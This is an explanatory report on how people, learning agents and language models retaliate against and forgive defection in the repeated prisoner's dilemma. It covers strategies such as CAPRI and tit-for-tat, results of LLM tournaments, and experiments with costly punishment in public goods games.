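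Two rounds of memory would not be enough for these rules. Suppose Alice has just punished Bob and returns to cooperation, but he defects again. In the last two rounds, she defected and then he did, which looks the same as Bob punishing her for a mistake. She accepts the blame and cooperates, so he can exploit her a second time. She then retaliates while he cooperates, and he can repeat the cycle. Bob averages 3.33 points a round and Alice 1.67. With a third round of memory, Alice can see that Bob defected first, so she does not accept the blame.

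CAPRI also exploits unconditional cooperators. If Alice, playing CAPRI, defects by mistake, she cooperates in the next round, expecting punishment. If her partner cooperates too, none of the first four rules applies, so she defects from then on. This keeps unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift, but it is harsh on a partner who has done nothing wrong.

In Murase and Baek's simulations, CAPRI was the most common single strategy across almost the whole range of population sizes, error rates and benefits of cooperation they tried. Murase and Baek also prove that no mutant has a better chance of replacing a friendly rival than a neutral mutant would. This is weaker than evolutionary stability, because a neutral mutant can still take over by chance. The simulations were also a fairly easy test, because nearly all the competing strategies depended only on the partner's last move.

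### When players learn instead of copying

Wolfe and Plotkin studied players who adjust their own strategies instead of copying others. They gave 2,500 players random values of reciprocity p and forgiveness q. Cooperating lowered a player's score by ½ and raised the partner's by 1. At each step, every player played everyone else and changed p and q slightly in the direction that would raise its own average score fastest. A player's learning rate determined how much it changed them.

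When all players had the same learning rate, 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it ended close to generous tit-for-tat, with nearly the highest possible joint score.

The formula from the discussion of evolutionary stability explains why. Cooperating raises a player's score only against partners whose r = p − q is above c/b, here ½. Few players in a random population are that reciprocal, so at first everyone learns to cooperate less. Fast learners soon defect almost unconditionally, while slow learners have barely changed and some still have a high p. Against defectors, a player almost never gets to respond to cooperation, so p hardly affects its score, but every defection it forgives lowers its score. Its q therefore falls 999 times as fast as its p, and a slow learner with a high p ends up playing something like tit-for-tat.

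Eventually nobody forgives, and what happens next depends on how many highly reciprocal players (those with a high p) are left. When learning rates vary, enough remain to make cooperation worthwhile, so p rises and players then become more forgiving. When learning rates are equal, too few remain, and the rest of the population pulls their p down.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. Populations that began with varied rates still reached cooperation when switched to equal rates that were low enough, but switching to varied rates did not save populations that had begun with equal ones from ending in defection. Variation therefore helps by keeping reciprocal players in the population through the early collapse.

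The cooperative population settles where players forgive half of all defections, which is the most that generous tit-for-tat can forgive in this game (1 − c/b) without making exploitation profitable. If forgiveness rises above that level, some players begin to exploit it and the others become less forgiving in response. With varied learning rates, these swings die down instead of growing into the cycles seen in models where players copy strategies. In 500 simulations of each kind, populations with varied rates always recovered from disturbances to their strategies, while those with equal rates never did.

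Varied learning rates do not guarantee cooperation. No amount of variation produced it when the benefit of cooperating was too small relative to its cost, and populations of only ten players had mixed results. Adding small random changes to each update led large populations to something close to generous tit-for-tat even with equal learning rates, but two such players learning only from each other still ended in mutual defection.

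## How do learning agents and language models respond to defection?

When two of Wolfe and Plotkin's players learned only from each other, they ended up in mutual defection. Reinforcement learning agents often do too. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out moves and gradually becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more points. An independent learner does this without taking into account that its partner is also learning.

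### Why independent learners end up defecting

Before training, both agents play roughly at random. Against a random partner, defecting averages 3 points a round and cooperating 1.5, so both agents learn to defect more often. Once the partner nearly always defects, defecting still earns more, about 1 point compared with about 0 for cooperating. Cooperating would earn more only if it made the partner cooperate later, and neither agent has learned to respond that way.

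Random exploration rarely gets two learning agents out of mutual defection. Suppose both have learned to defect but still pick a random move in 10% of rounds. Each then cooperates in 5% of rounds, and both cooperate in only one round in 400. When one agent cooperates, it scores 0 in 95% of cases because the other defects.

An agent learns more from a partner that punishes defection by a fixed rule. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that remembers the last round and has a discount factor above 2/3 does best by cooperating. It can discover this by trial and error, because tit-for-tat always responds to a given move in the same way.

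In 2017 Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, researchers at Facebook, extended tit-for-tat to video games, where no single button press counts as a defection. They trained a cooperative strategy by rewarding agents for their joint score, and a selfish one by rewarding each agent for its own score. Their agent starts with the cooperative strategy and keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by departing from it. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish strategy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

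The running total resembles the anger counter in Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues' agents, but it adds up the sizes of offences instead of counting them. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, punishing a lone defection this way would take at least two rounds.

Some agents do not have to learn to retaliate because their designers built it in. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues instead built agents that allow for how their own behaviour will change what their partner learns next. Two such agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat.

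### Language models against random partners

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can play without training on the game. A researcher describes the payoffs and the earlier rounds in a prompt, and the model replies with a move.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, three early models each played 100 games of 100 rounds against each of a range of partners that cooperated at random, with probabilities from 0 to 100%. Llama 2 hardly cooperated with partners that cooperated in less than about 40% of rounds, but its cooperation rate rose steeply above that point. GPT-3.5's rate changed more gradually. Llama 3 cooperated almost all the time with the partner that always cooperated, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with every other partner.

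Fontana and colleagues' own estimates match Llama 3's play to grim trigger, although they call the model exploitative. Against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, a grim player meets its first defection in round 10 on average and then defects in every later round, so it cooperates in only about 10 of 100 rounds. Most of those later defections follow cooperative moves by the partner, and the study's measure counts them as unprovoked. Llama 3 did not defect against the partner that always cooperated, as an exploiter would have.

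*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* tested how changing a model's personality affected retaliation. The researchers identified patterns in the internal activity of the language model Mistral-Nemo that corresponded to personality traits, and strengthened or weakened them during ten-round games.

| Median rate | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
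|---|---|---|
| Defects after a random partner defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Cooperates after a random partner returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Cooperates with an unconditional defector | 0.00 | 0.44 |

The unsteered figures would also fit a model that always defects. The steered model is clearly more forgiving, but it also keeps cooperating with a partner that never cooperates.

When two copies steered to be agreeable played each other and could announce moves beforehand, they served 60% fewer years in prison than two unsteered copies. A pair serves between 2 and 6 years a round in this version of the game, so the unsteered pair must have averaged at least 5. Agreeableness therefore helps most when both players have it.

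### How long does a model hold a defection against its partner?

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), by Elif Akata and colleagues, studied six families of models and found GPT-4 particularly unforgiving, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). After a partner defected once, GPT-4 always defected from then on, even if the partner later cooperated.

Whether never forgiving is a mistake depends on the partner. Suppose the partner defects in round 1 of a ten-round game and then cooperates whatever GPT-4 does. With this report's payoffs, GPT-4 would score 45 points by never forgiving and 27 by forgiving at once. If the partner instead plays tit-for-tat after its first defection, GPT-4 would score 13 by never forgiving and still 27 by forgiving at once. A test in which the partner always cooperates after one defection therefore cannot show whether a model that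 keeps defecting is holding a grudge or exploiting its partner.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models, including several from early 2026. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated after their partner cooperated and after their partner defected. The difference between the two rates is a measure of reciprocity.

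| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

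These rates combine ten cooperation games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models played each game only once against each opponent, so small differences between these models mean little.

Six of the nine models clearly retaliated. The two small GPT-5 models defected almost regardless of what their partners did, so their low forgiveness is not evidence of punishment. Llama 3.3 cooperated slightly more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, which would reward a partner for defecting.

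The share of defections a model forgives cannot show whether it plays like tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because both strategies defect immediately after a defection and differ only once the partner cooperates again. Affonso compares the Claude models to tit-for-tat and calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they forgave fewer than 3% of defections. GPT-4.1 forgave a smaller share than Gemini 3 Pro, but Affonso groups it with Claude.

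The Gemini models' lower rates after cooperation fit grim trigger better, but part of the gap arises because Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro never cooperated in round 10, when the partner could no longer punish them. A model that always cooperated with a cooperative partner before round 10 but defected then would have a rate of 89%. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, so the threat of punishment cannot fully explain its cooperation.

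### Forgiving and unforgiving models in evolving tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put language models into populations with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They ran seven tournaments, each with five phases, and higher-scoring players became more common from one phase to the next. Six tournaments had 24 players, with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two models. Each game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and no game lasted more than 30 rounds.

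In the tournament where games had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2% of its moves and grew from 2 players to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and had disappeared by the third phase. It retaliated five times, but the game ended immediately each time. Tit-for-tat disappeared in the same phase and grim trigger in the next. With only a 25% chance of another round, no punishing strategy could have deterred a self-interested partner.

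The players in the last tournament were four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a program that tried to infer its partner's strategy. Each game had a 10% chance of ending after each round.

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting | Cooperates after mutual defection | Final number of players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% | 5 |
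| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 6 |

All three models cooperated about 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, so Akin's two conditions for a strategy that a patient partner cannot exploit can be roughly applied to them. GPT-4o mini and Gemini meet both conditions, and Claude 3 Haiku narrowly fails both. If these rates held in a long game, a partner who defected every other round against Claude 3 Haiku would average about 3.1 points, slightly more than by always cooperating, while Claude would average about 2.0. The same partner would average only about 2.1 against GPT-4o mini. Claude's forgiveness did not hurt it much in the actual games, probably because few of its partners tried to take advantage of it.

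The forgiveness rates also depended on the opponents, so a single number doesn't describe how forgiving a model is. In an earlier tournament among the classic strategies, with the same 10% chance of ending, GPT-4o mini forgave only 15.5% of the defections that exploited it and Gemini 3.4%. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two players in the final population could easily be luck.

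*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* has the largest field of opponents, with models playing against 240 classic strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round, and each pair played 20 times. Singh and colleagues report that the models did at least as well as the best classic strategies.

They also changed the partner's strategy in the middle of a game and compared the best model with ten people. In their results table, the model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust and people took 5.4, but the introduction describes the models as slower. Against partners with a fixed strategy, the model supposedly cooperated 81% of the time and averaged 4.25 points, but a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4 points with the stated payoffs. These inconsistencies make the study weak evidence about how quickly models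 respond to a betrayal.

### Strategies that models write in advance

A model can also write a complete strategy before the game starts. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked each of four models for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, using a method from a 2025 study by Willis and colleagues. The models turned their strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. The table shows what happened when aggressive strategies played cooperative ones.

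| Model that wrote the strategies | Aggressive side cooperates | Cooperative side cooperates | Aggressive side's points a round | Cooperative side's points a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 29.8% | 1.893 | 1.890 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 8.8% | 1.244 | 1.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 63.0% | 2.400 | 2.397 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.079 | 1.074 |

The cooperative strategies clearly punish defection. They almost always cooperate with each other, but against aggressive opponents they cooperate almost exactly as often as the opponent does, as tit-for-tat would. Over 1,000 rounds, the aggressive side finishes only 3 to 5 points ahead on average, which is at most the lead it would get from exploiting its partner once.

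Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 players, four of each type, until one type took over. Aggressive players won 2% of these runs for three of the models and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive players won 14% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% for Claude and 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Errors remove much of the advantage of cooperative strategies, as they do for tit-for-tat.

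### A betrayal followed by an apology

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether an agent running on Google's Gemini Pro would forgive a partner that made amends. They used a Cournot game, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the players are tempted to defect: each firm can gain by producing more, but both earn less if both do.

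Each of the two agents had settled on 3.75 units, for a profit of 28.1. In round 6 the researchers set one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, which earns that agent 31.6 and leaves the other with 21.1. The other agent responded by raising its output to 5. In round 7 the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5 as an "apology", and the other agent returned to 3.75.

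The agent's return to an output of 3.75 looks like real forgiveness, because its most profitable reply to the partner's output of 2.5 would have been 6.25. The retaliation was closer to self-defence, because the agent's most profitable reply to a partner producing 5.625 would have been about 4.7. Producing 5 instead lowered its own profit by only 0.1 and its partner's by about 1.8.

The apology was a cut in output that left the apologizer worse off, made without words. It resembles contrite tit-for-tat, in which the offender accepts a low score to restore cooperation. But this was one scripted sequence, and the agent may have been following instructions. Yao and colleagues' example prompt, from another game, instructs agents to punish a partner who exploits them and to match one who cooperates.

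### Mistaking a punisher for a defector

A model can respond badly to defection because it misunderstands why its partner defected. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a fairly small DeepSeek model play 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 each against an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 70% and showed the last ten rounds.

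The model writes out its reasoning before it moves. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and measured which type of partner and which move the model assigned the highest probability. The table gives the results before the reasoning starts and after it ends.

| Partner | Identified correctly, before | After | Probability of best move, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
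| Unconditional cooperator | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Unconditional defector | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random player | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning made the model's moves worse only against tit-for-tat. As mutual defections filled the recent history, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an unconditional defector and kept defecting. In 95% of the rounds where its final answer about tit-for-tat was wrong, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in its reasoning.

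After ten rounds of mutual defection, an agent can tell a tit-for-tat partner from an unconditional defector only by cooperating. At a continuation probability of 0.7, an agent that cooperates from then on with a tit-for-tat partner earns 7 points on average, compared with 3.3 if it keeps defecting. An agent that tries cooperation once against an unconditional defector loses 1 point, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 21%.

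The high score against grim trigger is misleading. Once the model has defected, defecting again is its best move, so it scores well for responding correctly to a punishment that it caused.

### Do the models already know the game?

Books and papers about the prisoner's dilemma are probably in the models' training text, so a model that plays tit-for-tat may be repeating advice from that text. Researchers have tried to prevent this by disguising the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) called the moves blue and yellow and did not name the game in the prompt. Affonso replaced the moves' names with random letters.

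A language model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma even when the prompt doesn't name it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues left out the name, but in one game their model's output raised the possibility that its partner was playing tit-for-tat. They did call the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect" and used the standard payoffs, which made the game easy to recognise.

Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game more heavily, presenting it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. Aggressive strategies then took over more often for all four models. The rate rose from 2% to 5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Familiarity with the game may therefore explain some of the cooperation in other studies, although the disguised prompts also differed in other ways.

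Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorisation would not have helped the models much in their tournaments, because the models could not know who they were facing or when a game would end. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised a winning sequence of moves, but they could still have remembered general advice, such as to retaliate and then forgive.

### How much does the prompt matter?

A language model can play differently even when its incentives stay the same. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round game by 0.1, 1 or 10, which does not affect any of the conditions for deterring defection. GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were small, while Mistral Large tended to defect less.

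When the prompt told both players to be cooperative, GPT-4o and Mistral Large defected much more in Vietnamese than in English. Some of the differences between languages may be due to confusion. Huynh and colleagues suspect that in Vietnamese, with the smallest payoffs, Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximizing its penalty instead of minimizing it.

They also trained a program to recognise which of four classic strategies a model was using. It classified 46.5% of Llama 3.1's games as win-stay, lose-shift, and detected unconditional defection most often in games played in Arabic. The four strategies did not include grim trigger, which retaliates and never forgives, so the program could not correctly label a model that played that way.

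The amount of history in the prompt can also change the result. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Llama 2 learned to defect against an unconditional defector within about ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the whole history, it gradually returned to cooperating and always cooperated after round 50. A reader who saw only the whole-history results might have mistaken a failure to use the history for forgiveness.

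Fontana and colleagues checked for such problems by asking the models about the rules, past moves and scores. The models answered most of these questions with 80% to 100% accuracy. Singh and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. The accuracy check is more useful, because picking one stable prompt doesn't show how the model would behave with another.

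### Do the stated reasons drive the moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations from the models and had two other language models classify a tenth of them. When games had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in 99% of its explanations and almost always defected. GPT-4o mini mentioned it in only 3 of 10 explanations and cooperated every time. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning in these explanations affects the models' moves.

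We would also expect this pattern if a model chose its move first and then wrote an explanation to fit it. In one case, GPT-4o mini wrote that there was a 75% chance the game would end, then cooperated to build trust for later rounds.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues have better evidence, because they removed sentences from the model's reasoning and measured the effect on what followed. In one game, deleting the sentence stating that the partner had nearly always cooperated changed the model's predictions for the later sentences that gave its conclusion about the partner's type. Across all five partners, the model's estimate of its partner also tended to change before its likely move did.

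The written reasoning is still incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words the model is closest to producing. In 71% of rounds, words such as "punish" and "retaliate" appeared in this translation but not in the written reasoning. They did not suppress these signals to see whether the model would play differently, so it is unclear whether the signals affected its moves.

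## Does adding a separate, costly punishment help?

A tit-for-tat player can punish a partner only by defecting. Costly punishment lets a player impose a fine instead. If players decide on fines after seeing each other's moves, a player can fine a partner for defecting and still cooperate in the next round.

A fine can also do more harm than defection. A partner can limit its losses from grim trigger by defecting too, but defecting does not protect it from a fine.

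In a group, a fine also has the advantage of penalizing only the defector. *When Punishment Pays* points out that players who stop cooperating because of one defector also hurt the members who did nothing wrong. But the cost of the fines can still outweigh the gains from extra cooperation.

### The "Winners don't punish" experiment

Dreber and colleagues tested this with 104 students in the Boston area. Each subject played an average of 24 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another. The table shows a subject's score for one round in the version where cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2.

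| Subject's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Punish | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The first and last rows are the same because punishing and cooperating both cost the subject 1 unit. The two actions differ only in their effect on the partner.

In theory, the punishment move is a strong deterrent. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 units. If the partner responds by defecting for one round and both then return to cooperation, the original defector loses only 1 unit in that round. If the partner punishes once instead, the defector loses 4 units even if it defects again. Since there is a 75% chance of another round, the expected loss from punishment is 3 units, which is more than the gain from defecting.

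Each subject took part in one of four sessions, which differed in whether punishment was available and in how much the partner gained from cooperation.

| Partner's gain from cooperation | Punishment available? | Share of moves that were cooperative | Share that were punishments | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 21.2% | – | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 43.0% | – | 0.86 |
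| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

The average scores can be calculated from how often each move was played, because each move changes the pair's joint score by a fixed amount. Cooperating adds 1 unit, or 2 in the version with the larger gain. Defecting moves 1 unit from the partner to the defector, so the joint score stays the same. Punishing subtracts 5 units from the joint score.

Dreber and colleagues found that the option to punish more than doubled cooperation in one version of their experiment and raised it by about 17 percentage points in the other, but did not significantly change the average payoff in either.

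To break even, each punishment needed to produce five extra cooperative moves when the partner's gain was 2, and two and a half when it was 3. Cooperation rose by about 4.1 moves per punishment in the first version and 2.9 in the second. Both results were close to break-even, so this experiment doesn't show that fines generally waste money. A somewhat larger benefit from cooperation, or somewhat fewer fines, would have made them profitable in the first version too.

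Individual subjects who punished more earned less, and the five highest earners in the version with the smaller gain from cooperation never punished. High earners tended to respond to defection by defecting, while low earners tended to use costly punishment. How often subjects cooperated or defected had no clear relation to their earnings.

### Did punishing cause the low earnings?

Subjects chose for themselves whether to punish, so something else about the punishers might explain their low scores. Dreber and colleagues found that punishers cooperated about as often as other subjects, so they were not simply more generous. Punishment was still linked to low scores when the researchers looked only at how often subjects punished after a defection, which makes it less likely that the punishers had just met more defectors. The link also held in the last quarter of the games, after subjects had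 gained experience.

Dreber and colleagues found that each additional punishment went with an average score 0.042 units lower in one version and 0.029 lower in the other. Much of this difference is the punisher's immediate loss. A subject who punishes instead of defecting gives up 2 units at once, or about 0.025 units a round over the 79 or so rounds that each subject played. This loss accounts for more than half of the first figure and most of the second, and punishers got little of it back from their partners.

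The comparison also leaves out how punishers benefited everyone else. Subjects were anonymous and changed partners after every game, so anyone thinking of defecting had to worry that any partner might punish. Subjects who never punished benefited from that worry too. In the version with the smaller gain, unprovoked defections became more common as the session went on when subjects couldn't punish, but not when they could. Other people's punishments therefore probably helped the winners, even though the winners may not have punished anyone.

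Dreber and colleagues made subjects give up cooperating in order to punish. Bone and colleagues did not impose this restriction, and they made some players stronger than others, reasoning that real punishers often have more power than their targets. Defectors were most likely to switch to cooperation if their partner had cooperated, and adding a fine brought no further benefit. In some circumstances, a fine made the fined player more likely to defect and fine the punisher in return. The poor results for punishment in pairs are therefore not just a side effect of the earlier design.

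### Were the games too short?

A fine costs the punisher something now and can benefit them only later. If each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, a punisher can expect an average of three more rounds with the same partner. Suppose the partner will keep defecting unless fined, and a successful fine leads to mutual cooperation from the next round on. Fining leaves the punisher 2 units worse off in that round than defecting would. If it works, the punisher gains 1 unit in each later round, or 2 in the version with the larger gain.

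| Chance of another round | Expected later rounds | Success rate needed, partner's gain of 2 | Success rate needed, partner's gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 11% | 5% |

Fines thus had to work very reliably to be worthwhile in the games that Dreber and colleagues used, but in longer games they could be worthwhile even if they often failed. Dreber and colleagues acknowledged that punishment might increase average payoffs in longer experiments. Even in longer games, a punisher should prefer a fine to ordinary retaliation only if the fine is more likely to change the partner's behaviour.

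*When Punishment Pays* offers a more optimistic calculation for groups. It assumes that a punished defector spends one more unit on cooperation for every unit lost, that enough rounds remain to do so, and that cooperation still has room to increase. If cooperating has a net cost of c to the cooperator and gives each other member b, a fine of q units leads to q/c extra acts of cooperation, which give the punisher qb/c. In a typical experiment with three players, c is 1/3, b is 2/3 and q is 3, so a punisher who spends 1 unit gets 6 back.

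### Fines in public goods games

The longest tests of costly punishment use the public goods game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma for groups. Each player receives tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. The group earns most if everybody contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their tokens. Free riders are players who contribute little or nothing.

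In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter set out to show that many cooperators will pay to punish free riders even when they cannot expect to benefit later. Their better-known 2002 experiment tested this strictly by having subjects play six rounds in groups of four, never meeting the same person twice. A subject could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another group member, but any improvement in that member's behaviour would benefit only their later groups, not the punisher.

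Most subjects punished anyway, and contributions were much higher than without punishment. However, *When Punishment Pays* reports that both individuals and groups ended up with lower payoffs. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that people also punish when others do not find out immediately, which suggests that many want to punish for its own sake and not only for what they gain from it.

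In 2008 Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested whether playing more rounds would change the effect of fines on earnings. The University of Nottingham describes the design in *The benefits of punishment* (2008). Groups of three played either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without fines. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid 0.5 units to each member of the group. Each unit a player spent on a fine took 3 units from the target.

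If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 30 units a round, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. Each token contributed therefore added 0.5 units to the group's total, while each unit spent on fines removed 4. For the group to break even, each unit spent on fines had to lead to at least eight extra tokens in contributions, which is much easier when a free rider who starts contributing has 40 rounds left.

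Punishment was moderately harmful in the 10-round games but highly beneficial in the 50-round games. Few fines were needed in the long games because the threat of punishment usually kept people contributing. The researchers concluded that the costs of punishment "become negligible" in the long run, as quoted in Reason magazine.

Cooperation was less stable near the end of the game. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes players taking chances or punishing others with impunity in the closing rounds. Sefton pointed out that people were still willing to punish free riders in the last round, when they had nothing left to gain, and attributed this to emotion.

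This is the best evidence that the losses found by Dreber and colleagues came partly from short games. It does not show that fines would have raised earnings in longer two-person games, because a player in a pair can already punish the defector alone by defecting. In a group without fines, players can punish a free rider only by hurting everyone.

### How strong a fine, and how good the information?

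The effect of a fine also depends on how much it takes from the target. *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005) varied how much each unit of punishment removed. Dreber and colleagues reviewed the earlier experiments in 2008 and found only this one in which punishment had raised the average payoff.

Ambrus and Greiner (2011) varied the severity of punishment and the quality of players' information in long public goods games. When players could see exactly what others had contributed, harsher punishment raised contributions and average earnings. When the information was imperfect, ordinary fines significantly lowered earnings, even in the long run. Very severe fines brought earnings back to about the level without punishment, because the gains from extra cooperation only just covered the cost of punishment.

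Mistakes about who defected therefore make costly punishment less effective, as they do tit-for-tat. This limits what we can conclude from the 50-round games, because their players knew what everyone had contributed.

Fines may be more harmful if they reduce the target's ability to contribute later. In an example from Rockenbach and Wolff (2017), punishment weakens some members of a group of hunters, so the next day's prey may be smaller, and everyone then eats less and hunts worse. In most experiments, players get the same number of new tokens every round however heavily others have fined them, so this loss cannot build up.

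### When people punish cooperators

All these calculations assume that fines fall on defectors. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found that people often fine cooperators instead. They ran the same public goods game in 16 cities around the world. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target.

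In some cities, people punished almost only those who had contributed less than they did, but in others they punished high contributors about as much as low ones. Herrmann and colleagues call punishing people who cooperate "antisocial punishment". In some places there was enough of it to cancel the usual effect of fines on cooperation.

With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 of the 20 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston, although the rules and payoffs were the same everywhere. Results from Boston or Nottingham may therefore not hold elsewhere. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. These are correlations across only 16 groups, so they don't show which differences between the societies matter.

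*When Punishment Pays* explains why antisocial punishment is so damaging. If people fine cooperators as well as defectors, a cooperator bears both the cost of cooperating and the fine, so the fine gives nobody a reason to cooperate. The paper's model allows players to fine only defectors, which makes its results more favourable to punishment.

### When the target can hit back

Some people who punish high contributors may be taking revenge for an earlier fine. Standard public goods experiments make revenge difficult because players do not learn who fined them, though in daily life people usually know who punished them.

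Nikos Nikiforakis tested the effect of revenge in an experiment published in 2008. After each round of fines, players learned who had punished them and could punish that person in return. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a version with no punishment.

Counter-punishment can be even more destructive in pairs. In the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, two subjects who started fining each other finished a single game with −20 and −14 units. The subject with −20 ranked last of the 30 in that session.

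Longer games give players more time to recover the cost of fines but also more time for feuds. Engelmann and Nikiforakis compared 30-round public goods games with no punishment, with standard fines, and with fewer restrictions on who could punish whom and when. Standard fines raised earnings, as they had in the 50-round games of Gächter, Renner and Sefton. With fewer restrictions, players could take revenge, and earnings were not reliably higher than without punishment, even in the long run. The benefit of fines therefore seems to require a long game in which targets cannot easily retaliate.

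*When Punishment Pays* argues that fines can benefit the punisher even if, because of retaliation, the punisher loses as much as the target. By its formula, a punisher would still gain 2 units for each unit lost. But this result depends on the target eventually giving in and cooperating, and in the experiments with counter-punishment, people often kept punishing each other or gave up punishing.

### Do language models choose to punish?

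In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the same options. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Before each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group that had neither option. Each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group as a whole. A reward cost 1 token and gave the target 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from the target.

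The table includes five reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The last column shows what each model's agents would have earned from the same contributions if nobody had punished. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff | Payoff without punishment |
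|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
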